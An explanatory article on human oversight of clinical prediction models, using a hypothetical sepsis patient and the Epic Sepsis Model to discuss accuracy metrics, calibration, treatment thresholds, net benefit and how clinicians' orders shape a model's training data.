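# Human oversight of clinical machine-learning predictions at the point of care

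## What a bedside prediction is and what oversight of it can mean

A clinical prediction model is a rule that takes facts about a patient and gives the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Statisticians traditionally built such rules with regression analysis, but many newer ones come from machine-learning software that learns from large numbers of electronic health records. Hospitals run these newer models at the point of care, meaning when and where staff are treating the patient. Human oversight covers the ways people check these estimates and can step in before or after somebody acts on them.

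A hypothetical 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Her heart rate has risen since the morning, and her latest blood test shows a raised white cell count. Her electronic record displays a 15% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The hospital has set the system to send an alert at 10%, so her nurse receives a message and calls the doctor on duty. The doctor can start antibiotics and fluids at once, order tests and wait for the results, or continue the care already planned.

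### From the record to the outcome

The 15% is calculated from entries in the patient's record. One real system of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. Every 15 minutes it calculates a new score for each patient from age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs and procedures. Staff at the bedside can check these inputs. For example, a loose sensor may have produced the fast heart rate, and a nurse can count the pulse by hand. Missing inputs also matter. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is back, and at the University of Michigan about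 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis during that period.

The next step is to train the model, which means fitting it to past patients whose outcomes are known. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained Epic's second version on about 250,000 adult hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. A fixed rule labeled each visit as sepsis or no sepsis based on the record. The software then built a series of small decision trees. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The software keeps the splits that bring the scores closer to the labels, so no one specifies which combinations of signs matter.

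The choice of label affects every later step. When Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 later visits, 2.9% counted as sepsis under the definition common in research, 1.2% under the one used for American quality reporting, and 2.0% under the one used for public health surveillance. The hospital's analysts can inspect all of this, though the doctor on the ward cannot. The safest way is to run the model before launch with its output logged and hidden from staff.

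A model's output may not be a probability. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The model used for the woman on the ward is meant to output a true probability, and analysts can test whether it does.

The hospital takes or advises an action when the predicted probability exceeds a decision threshold. Hospitals set this threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms, and one borrowed from elsewhere may perform quite differently. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The hospital also decides who receives the alert and whether staff may mute it.

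Then the doctor sees the patient and can examine the wound, ask how she has been since the morning and look for another cause, such as pain or bleeding. An override, a decision not to follow the model's output, can stop the prediction from affecting her care. If the doctor does order antibiotics, someone can still stop them when the cultures come back clear, but the patient will already have had some doses.

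By the next day, the hospital can compare the prediction with whether she developed sepsis. But if the antibiotics prevented sepsis, her record will show a high predicted risk followed by no sepsis, just as it would after a false alarm.

### What the accuracy figures count

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the Epic model silently in three Boston-area hospitals over 31,951 hospital stays. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, the value Epic suggests for a first evaluation. Scaled to 1,000 stays and rounded, their results look like this:

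| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| No sepsis | 120 | 847 | 967 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert fires, here 20 of 33 (62% before rounding). For these patients, only the eight hours before onset count. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 20 of 140 (14.5% before rounding), or about six false alerts for every true one. The alert did not fire in 88% of the stays without sepsis, but those stays are so numerous that the other 12% account for most of the alerts.

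Sensitivity is calculated among the patients who turn out to have sepsis, and at two in the afternoon nobody knows who they are. The doctor has only the alert, and positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who turn out to have sepsis. That share is an average over everyone above the threshold, from borderline cases to the gravely ill, so it does not give the risk of the particular woman in the bed, which her 15% prediction is meant to give.

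Whether it does depends on the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 patients given a 15% risk develop sepsis. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. The woman's record would then show a risk of 0.15% instead of 15%, and no alert would go out.

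Milder versions of this happen with real models. Van Calster and colleagues used data from 894 women to test a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. They conclude that no AUROC, however high, can show by itself that a model is useful, because it doesn't account for how much each kind of error harms the patient.

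Results also depend on whether one counts hospital stays or hours. Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each stay once, by its highest score. When they checked each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They used a version of the model not adjusted to local patients. Wong and colleagues studied versions tuned to each of four health systems and got higher AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours, but the positive predictive value was still only 3% to 5%. For a doctor who answers alerts one at a time, these hourly figures are closer to actual working conditions than the figures in the table.

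### Present state, forecast and effect of treatment

"15% risk of sepsis" could be a diagnosis, meaning the probability that a patient has sepsis now, or a forecast, meaning the probability that she will develop it within some period. In practice, sepsis models fall between the two. In the cases where the score in the Boston study crossed the threshold before onset, it did so a median of two hours ahead, when an infection may already be well under way.

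The doctor cannot learn from either reading how much antibiotics would change the woman's risk. That requires two probabilities for the same woman, one with treatment now and one without. The case for antibiotics is much stronger if they would lower her risk from 15% to 5% than if they would lower it only to 14%. A standard model does not provide this pair. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model that ignores treatment gives the risk under whatever care patients received when the data were collected. The 15% therefore already reflects the antibiotics that doctors gave to earlier patients like her.

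Adding treatment to the model as another input does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a model of heart disease and stroke risk built on data from over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the entry is changed to "no tablets", the figure drops to 8%. The tablets are very unlikely to be raising her risk; people who take them tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. Estimating a treatment's effect requires randomised trials, or causal inference methods that correct for such differences between patients. Most bedside models are based on neither, so the doctor, or whoever wrote the hospital's treatment protocol, has to judge whether a treatment will help a patient who is at risk.

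### In the loop, on the loop, and over the whole system

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. By this definition, someone who can see an error but has no power to act on it does not provide effective oversight, whatever their job title.

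When a clinician is in the loop, they must approve each output before anyone acts on it. The woman's alert works this way. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterioration alert that a clinician likewise reviews before any test or treatment. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend clinician review, but objects that this assumes clinicians with no time to spare can look after patients and also reliably catch a complex system's mistakes. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, the clinician would need to know how the system fails, see the underlying clinical information, and have enough time and authority to reject its output. Approval tends to turn into rubber-stamping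 when the flow of cases is heavy, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this more likely.

A clinician on the loop lets the system act, monitors it and can step in. Automated insulin delivery is the clearest medical case. A sensor reads the patient's glucose, an algorithm predicts where it is heading, and a pump adjusts the background insulin without waiting for approval. At home, the patient does most of the monitoring and can switch the automation off, while clinicians review the data later. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* reports a small randomised trial of such a system in hospital, among surgical patients with diabetes. Their glucose stayed in the target range 76% of the time with the automated system and 61% with a conventional pump. On the surgical ward, an on-the-loop system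 might order blood cultures for the woman as soon as her risk passed 10% and leave the doctor to cancel them. The value of that oversight would depend largely on whether the doctor saw the order in time for cancelling to make a difference.

A hospital committee oversees the system as a whole rather than deciding individual patients' cases. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, recommends that the committee include data scientists, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients. According to *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, the committee should approve the purpose, the eligible patients and the measures to monitor before launch, and afterwards watch for worsening calibration or a growing load of false alarms. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiology committee that restricts a tool for reading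 head scans to certain groups of patients. Action at this level can also stop a system quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused all its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many.

Some failures are visible only across many patients. The first version of the Epic model was in use in hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* attributes the delay to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which gives them no view of calibration across a population. A committee works from totals, but by the time these look wrong, patients have already been harmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*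 (2026) therefore favours layering oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval reserved for the most serious decisions and the most vulnerable people.

### What the case leaves open

Whether a clinician must decide before anyone acts on a prediction depends partly on the action. Blood cultures may well not need that step, since an unnecessary set does the woman little harm. It is harder to justify starting antibiotics or a transfer to intensive care automatically when a prediction crosses a threshold. The need for a clinician's decision also depends on whether doctors correct more errors than they introduce when they review predictions.

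Finding a pattern is hard to separate from making a decision. Although the model formally only estimates and the doctor decides, other people had chosen what counts as sepsis, and that a 10% chance of it was worth an interruption, before the message reached the nurse.

If the 15% estimate is accurate and the doctor gives antibiotics to every patient like her, about 85 in 100 would not have developed sepsis anyway, whereas if the doctor waits each time, about 15 in 100 will go on to develop it. Somebody has to be able to defend that choice to the patient it went badly for, and it is not obvious whether that should be the doctor, the people who set the threshold or the company that sold the model.

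## How a probability becomes a decision

The doctor reading the woman's 15% risk of sepsis can mistakenly give her antibiotics she does not need or withhold them while sepsis develops. The model's estimate is based on how often sepsis follows certain signs and does not account for how bad each mistake would be for her. The main proposal for separating prediction from decision is therefore to use a short calculation that combines the model's probability with the values of the people who bear the consequences, above all the patient.

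### The treatment threshold

The calculation goes back to the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it using four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the condition and the doctor may or may not treat. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. B is the utility that treatment adds for a patient who has the condition, and H is the utility it takes away from a patient who does not.

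Call the probability of the condition p. Treatment then has an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, so it is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

treat when p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the doctor judges that antibiotics would do the woman nine units of good if she has sepsis (B = 9) and one unit of harm if she does not (H = 1). The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a predicted risk of 15%, her expected gain is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and her expected loss is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the doctor treats her. If B is 4, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With the same prediction, the expected gain falls to 0.60 while the loss is still 0.85, so the doctor waits. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so the units need no definition. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes that ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians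 and between patients.

B depends on facts as well as values. A doctor might set B at 4 rather than 9 because this patient fears sepsis less than most, or because antibiotics seem less likely to work in her case. The second reason is a factual claim about treatment, and a sepsis model provides no evidence for it.

Doctors can often run a test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds this option and derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats at once. Between them, the doctor tests and decides based on the result. The thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is, as well as on the treatment. For the woman on the ward, a blood test that comes back within the hour is more useful than a culture that takes a day,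 because sepsis can advance in the meantime.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), used the same reasoning to judge a whole model. They started from the idea that the probability at which a patient would accept treatment shows how that patient weighs a false alarm against a missed case. Someone who would accept treatment at 10% is in effect willing to have nine people treated needlessly so that one ill person is treated. For a threshold t, the exchange rate is t/(1 − t), which is the same as H/B. The model's net benefit is then

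TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where N is the number of patients, TP (true positives) the number of ill patients the model flags, and FP (false positives) the number it flags who are not ill.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags 70 of the ill patients and 230 of the others. Its net benefit is 0.070 − 0.230 × 1/9, or about 0.044.

| Strategy at a 10% threshold | Ill patients treated | Other patients treated | Net benefit |
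|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those the model flags | 70 | 230 | 0.044 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) explain in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* that net benefit is measured in true positives. A net benefit of 0.044 is equivalent to treating 44 ill patients in every 1,000 and nobody else. Treating everyone has a net benefit of zero here because 10% of these patients are ill and the threshold is also 10%, so in every 1,000 patients, the benefit to the 100 who are ill cancels the harm to the 900 who are not.

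*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains such results through positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill. Using the model is better than treating no one if that share is above the threshold, and here it is 70 of 300, or 23%. By the same algebra, using the model is better than treating everyone if the share of ill patients among those it does not flag is below the threshold, and here that share is 30 of 700, or about 4%.

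We can use this to check the sepsis alerts in the Boston study, which had 24 false alerts for each true one when counted by the hour. Acting on all of them is worthwhile only if acting on a true alert does more than 24 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm. That is plausible when the action is a nurse taking a second look, at least if we ignore how constant interruptions affect a ward, but much less plausible when the action is a course of antibiotics.

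Two models can have the same net benefit and still lead to different numbers of people being treated. A model that flagged 60 ill patients and 140 others would also have a net benefit of 0.044. Compared with the model in the table, it misses ten more ill patients but flags 90 fewer people who are not ill. These differences cancel out if missing one ill patient is considered as bad as treating nine people unnecessarily, but a patient who weighed those harms differently would prefer one model to the other.

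Using a sensitive test can be worse than treating everyone the same way without it. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood protein that can point to prostate cancer. Doctors would normally take a biopsy from all of them, and 25 have an aggressive tumour. A new marker finds 22 of the 25 and avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone has a slightly higher net benefit than using the marker (0.167 against 0.164). At 20%, using the marker has the higher net benefit. The marker's usefulness depends on how much a man minds a needless biopsy compared with a late diagnosis.

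A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds so that readers can see the net benefit at the threshold they would use. Some researchers have used the curve to choose the threshold, recommending treatment at thresholds where the model performs well. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call this a fundamental misunderstanding. Researchers have to set the reasonable range of thresholds first, based on the harms of each kind of mistake.

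### Who draws the line

Some models output only "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The biostatistician Frank Harrell argues in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that such a classification is itself a premature decision. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so whoever builds the classifier makes that judgment for everyone who will use it. If the judgment changes, someone has to rework the rule, whereas people with different priorities can use the same probability. Harrell compares this to a weather forecast, from which he wants the chance of rain so that he can decide for himself whether to carry an umbrella.

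Harrell argues that the best action is often to gather more data, and that many treatments can be revised, as when a doctor starts a drug at a low dose and adjusts it later. This is his answer to the frequent objection from doctors that they need a yes or no because they must eventually act. Where a yes or no is necessary, he wants it made at the point of care. In *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* he adds that the utilities become known only when doctor and patient talk. He accepts classifiers for tasks like recognising printed letters, which have a single right answer, whereas two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

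*Decisions* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook, works through a case in which a yes or no loses the information the doctor needs. A patient may have a disease, and there are three treatments, each with a different effect on life expectancy in years:

| Treatment | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | −4 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | −1 |
| Intensive | 0 | −4 |

At a 60% probability of disease, patients lose an average of 2.4 years with the mild treatment, 1.6 with the intensive one and 1 with the intermediate one. The intermediate treatment is best at any probability between 25% and 75%. A classifier that outputs "yes" above 50% gives the same answer for patients at 60% and 90%, so the doctor cannot tell from it that the first should have the intermediate treatment and the second the intensive one.

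Harrell's arrangement needs a well-calibrated model. He discusses a deep-learning model that identifies patients who might need palliative care. It had an AUROC of 0.93, but when it predicted a 20% risk of dying, the actual risk was below 10%. A doctor with a threshold of 15% would act on those predictions by mistake, even if doctor and patient had weighed the harms carefully.

Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, connects prediction to treatment more closely than Harrell does. Manski, an economist, considers a clinician choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment. For a sore throat, for instance, the clinician can wait for the culture or prescribe an antibiotic now. He derives the same threshold from the patient's welfare and shows that it also determines the best yes-or-no prediction. If the threshold is 10%, the clinician should predict illness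 for a patient with a 15% chance of it, even though the patient is probably well. According to Manski, researchers in pattern recognition have assumed that the two mistakes are equally harmful, which puts the threshold at 50%. He also objects to computer scientists' practice of grading models by their accuracy on held-out test data, because that accuracy does not reflect the patient's welfare.

Manski grades an estimate by regret, the welfare a patient loses when the estimate leads to the worse treatment. Expected regret is the chance of that error multiplied by the size of the loss, and he looks for the estimate with the lowest worst-case expected regret. In one of his examples, a clinician has to decide whether a woman with immune thrombocytopenia, a disease in which a lack of platelets makes patients bleed, has a critical bleed. The treatment threshold is 40%, and the clinician has records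 of only ten women and ten men. On a scale where an untreated critical bleed is 0 and an untreated minor one is 1, using the women's records alone gives a worst-case expected regret of 0.040. Adding the men's records at about a third of the weight lowers it to 0.030.

That calculation includes the 40% threshold, so the person building the estimate needs to know something about the treatment decision. This complicates the view that modellers should supply a probability and leave all the values to others. Manski shows that worst-case regret falls towards zero as the number of observed patients grows, so the problem should matter little for a sepsis model trained on hundreds of thousands of visits, except perhaps for rare kinds of patient.

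The woman's hospital gives her doctor a probability, as Harrell would like, but sends the alert only above 10%. If the alert is meant to lead to antibiotics, that threshold implies a ratio of nine to one for every patient on the ward. Suppose the woman had a severe gut infection after her last course of antibiotics, and she and her doctor set the ratio at four to one, which makes her threshold 20%. The alert still goes out, but the doctor can override it after talking to her.

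The man in the next bed has a weakened immune system and a predicted risk of 7%. The benefit of early treatment might be 19 times the harm of an unneeded course for him, which puts his threshold at 5%, so he should have antibiotics. But his risk is below the system's alert threshold, so nobody considers treating him unless they happen to open his record. A clinician can easily correct for an alert threshold that is too low for a particular patient, but not for one that is too high, because no alert prompts a review.

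One threshold may also have to cover several actions. Checking on a patient does much less harm than giving antibiotics, so the formula gives it a lower threshold.

In published studies, researchers often choose the thresholds themselves. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested its model at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The developers chose these values because they lie above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. The intervention could be closer observation or drugs to stop bleeding, which carry very different risks. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)*, a Dutch study of young adults with psychotic disorders, kept the upper limit of 35% from the calculator's original paper. These choices affected only how the researchers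 judged their models. A hospital that uses such a threshold for its alerts also adopts someone else's judgment about whether missed cases or false alarms are worse.

Values can also enter through the choice of goal. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns that most treatment algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, while some patients would rather have less pain. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* sees a benefit in designers having to write such values down, because this opens them to discussion. That seems right for thresholds, since patients and staff can debate a 10% threshold in a hospital protocol, and who should answer for it, more easily than one doctor's unspoken habits.

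### Values without numbers

This requires someone to judge that one outcome matters four or nine times as much as another. *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that in everyday practice doctors often weigh benefit against harm by intuition. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a radiotherapy study, uses net benefit but states that the gains and losses in the formula are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

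In *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, the dermatologists Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue against relying on numerical scores for how much a patient values each outcome. They point out that a patient may know that avoiding a stroke matters more to her than avoiding a daily tablet, but that this is only a ranking. Scoring three outcomes 1, 2 and 3 expresses the same ranking as scoring them 1, 2 and 100, yet the two sets of scores can produce very different thresholds. They add that patients often form their preferences during the conversation, so a precise figure may partly reflect how the doctor asked.

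Their other argument is that the predicted risk and the threshold are both uncertain, and when their ranges overlap, a small change in either can reverse the advice. They calculate that if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of choosing the worse action is about 2% when the true difference between the actions is twice the typical error, 16% when it equals the typical error, and close to 50% when it is tiny. The argument applies to patients like the woman on the ward, whose predicted risk is 15% and whose threshold is somewhere between 10% and 20%.

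Sengupta and Panda propose keeping the rich statistical model but choosing the action by ordered rules. The system first removes options that are impossible or forbidden, then those that are clearly worse than another option, and treats remaining options that differ negligibly as equal. It prompts for more information or the patient's preference only after these steps. Their invented example is a man with severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism and little money. A system that adds up points for effectiveness, safety, cost and convenience may recommend a biologic drug that he cannot afford. The ordered rules remove biologics at the first step because of their price, then methotrexate because its danger to the liver puts it in a higher risk class than ciclosporin. The patient and doctor then choose among the remaining drugs.

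Supporters of thresholds can answer part of this. Vickers and colleagues need only a range of reasonable thresholds to judge a model, and they get it by asking doctors a familiar kind of question. In their example, a urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. A model with the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20% is worth using whatever a particular patient prefers. Quality-of-life values for individual outcomes are also sometimes available. *A preliminary prediction model for potentially guiding patient choices*, a Dutch study of breast cancer surgery, put such values into the threshold formula to find how likely a good cosmetic result must be for conserving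 the breast to be the better choice.

Vickers and colleagues' more basic reply is that nobody can use a prediction without some threshold. They point out that if a model gives a man a 40% risk of cancer and no one can say whether that is high or low, the prediction cannot guide a decision. Ordered rules need thresholds too, because somebody has to draw the border between "moderate" and "high" risk to the liver. If risk class comes first, no gain in effectiveness can make up for a drug being in the higher class, so the rule makes a stronger judgement about values than a ratio of nine to one does.

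Sengupta and Panda concede that calculated utilities can serve as a tie-breaker when the outcomes are well defined, such as death or major bleeding, or when someone has properly elicited the patient's values. They also warn that their own rules become too cautious if designers assume too much uncertainty. They want trials to compare the two kinds of system by net benefit, which requires a range of thresholds. The advantages they expect, such as fewer unnecessary tests, are so far predictions that those trials would test.

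The dispute matters most for patients near the threshold. If reasonable thresholds for antibiotics run from 10% to 20%, the doctor can leave a patient at 2% untreated and treat a patient at 60% without settling on an exact ratio. At 15%, the decision depends on the ratio, and a figure the doctor makes up on the spot is weak support for either choice. Asking the woman which outcome she fears more, or ordering a quick test, is better than calculating the threshold more precisely.

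### Risk and the effect of treatment

Even with a well-calibrated model and an agreed set of values, clinicians still need evidence that treatment works. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, an article on AI in women's health, cites the MRC OV05/EORTC 55955 trial, in which doctors used a rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, to start chemotherapy earlier than they otherwise would have. The marker gave earlier warning, but the patients treated earlier did not live longer.

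Defenders of the threshold approach reply that the threshold already accounts for the treatment effect. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes a side effect as serious as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk at which the drug makes sense. If the drug lowered the relative risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%.

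Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the treatment threshold needs a different formula when the predicted event is the one that treatment should prevent. The classic threshold assumes that the patient either has the disease or does not, and that the utility of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability. Using it here would count the event twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities. Their threshold is instead the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction. Multiplying the harm by a weight can account for a patient's own values, so someone who minds the side effect half as much as the predicted event has half the threshold of someone who minds both equally.

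This formula applies if the woman's 15% is a forecast of sepsis that antibiotics might prevent. Suppose giving antibiotics to 100 patients does as much harm as two cases of sepsis. If the drugs would cut her risk from 15% to 5%, a relative reduction of two-thirds, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.67, or 3%, so she should have them. If they would cut it only to 14%, the threshold is 30%, so she should not.

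So the reply works only if someone has a good estimate of the treatment effect. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this effect for an individual patient, so the estimate has to come from groups of patients in trials. They also assume that treatment reduces risk by the same fraction at every level of risk, so the patients at highest risk gain the most. This assumption is often reasonable, but it could fail in sepsis if some patients get a very high score only once antibiotics can do little for them. Treating everyone above a threshold would then help the highest-scoring patients less than expected.

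Some models directly predict how much a treatment will reduce risk, and Vickers and colleagues note that a version of decision curve analysis exists for these models. For the more common kind of model, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends that developers state what happens above and below the threshold and whether the action is reversible. If the action itself can cause harm, it recommends a prospective study of patients as well as a decision curve. For the sepsis alert, this could be a trial comparing how many patients die on wards with and without the alert.

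## How clinical decisions shape the data a model learns from

Staff decisions affect everything a model learns from: the inputs, the labels that mark past patients as ill or well, and the outcomes, which treatment can change. Using a treatment threshold leaves the probability to the model and the value judgments to the patient and doctor, but this assumes that the probability comes from the patient's condition alone.

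### Inputs that record suspicion

Suppose the doctor examines the woman on the surgical ward, suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The order appears in her record well before the result does. If past patients with a lactate order had sepsis more often than those without one, her predicted risk may rise as soon as the doctor places the order. The higher figure may be accurate, but the increase reflects only what the doctor already suspected.

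Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, use the term clinician-initiated data for entries that result from a clinician's decision. A blood test ordered in the middle of the night suggests that someone is worried, while one that every patient gets in the morning gives little indication of what the doctor thinks. They cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white cell count were, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour.

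To see how well such entries alone can predict outcomes, they trained neural networks on 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The networks received demographic details, information from admission, and the first day's charges, which list the tests, drugs and services the hospital provided. A charge shows that a doctor ordered a test for heart damage but not what the test found. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared the results with published models that used full records, including test results, vital signs and notes:

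| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The gaps between the charge-based and full-record models are small, even though a patient admitted at 11:30 at night contributed only half an hour of charges. But the full-record models came from different patients at two hospitals, and demographic and admission details alone gave most of the accuracy. The comparison also shows only that records of staff activity are enough to predict fairly well, since the full-record models could have relied mainly on patients' physiology. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat the charge-based figures before anyone claims that it can guide doctors.

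A model that uses test orders to predict risk can mislead doctors. If a doctor orders a test for a serious condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out while the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why the predicted risk is high.

Ordinary training does not prevent this. As Yang, Jiao and colleagues point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), training reduces prediction error without distinguishing signs of illness from signs of a doctor's suspicion. They separate this problem from data leakage, in which developers train or test a model with information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code or a note written the next day. Developers can prevent leakage by rebuilding the record as it stood at each prediction, but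 this would not remove the lactate order, which was already in the record.

### The Epic models before staff suspect sepsis

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows how much the effect of clinical decisions on training data can matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from outside tests covering 922,754 patients, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

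Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether this version could identify patients before their doctors did. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. As a sign that staff suspected sepsis, they took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's accuracy depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

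| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. However, they built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Part of the fall must therefore have another cause. Less information is available earlier in a stay, and the illness may be less advanced.

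Yang and colleagues add that removing later predictions changes which patients and periods the analysis compares, so the size of the fall does not measure the clinicians' contribution. Whatever caused the fall, the first version could not pick out the patients who would develop sepsis before staff suspected it.

The second version did much better. When Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 against the same criteria in the same hospitals. The second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. But the warning time fell more at one site, Oregon Health & Science University, where the median warning in correctly flagged cases came 10.3 hours before the criteria were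 met and only 3.4 hours before the first order.

Staff in that study could see the alerts. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture, the model would appear to have predicted a suspicion that its own alert had caused. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the second version silently. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, which is common in research, they found an AUROC of 0.89. It did not fall when they kept only predictions made before a blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order.

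They conclude that accuracy did not drop significantly before staff recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. A second accuracy measure, which rises when the outcome is more common, went up at the same time, so the restriction had probably changed the mix of patients too. The two studies support using the second version before staff act, but they do not establish how much it depends on earlier, unrecorded worry.

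### Testing a model before recognition

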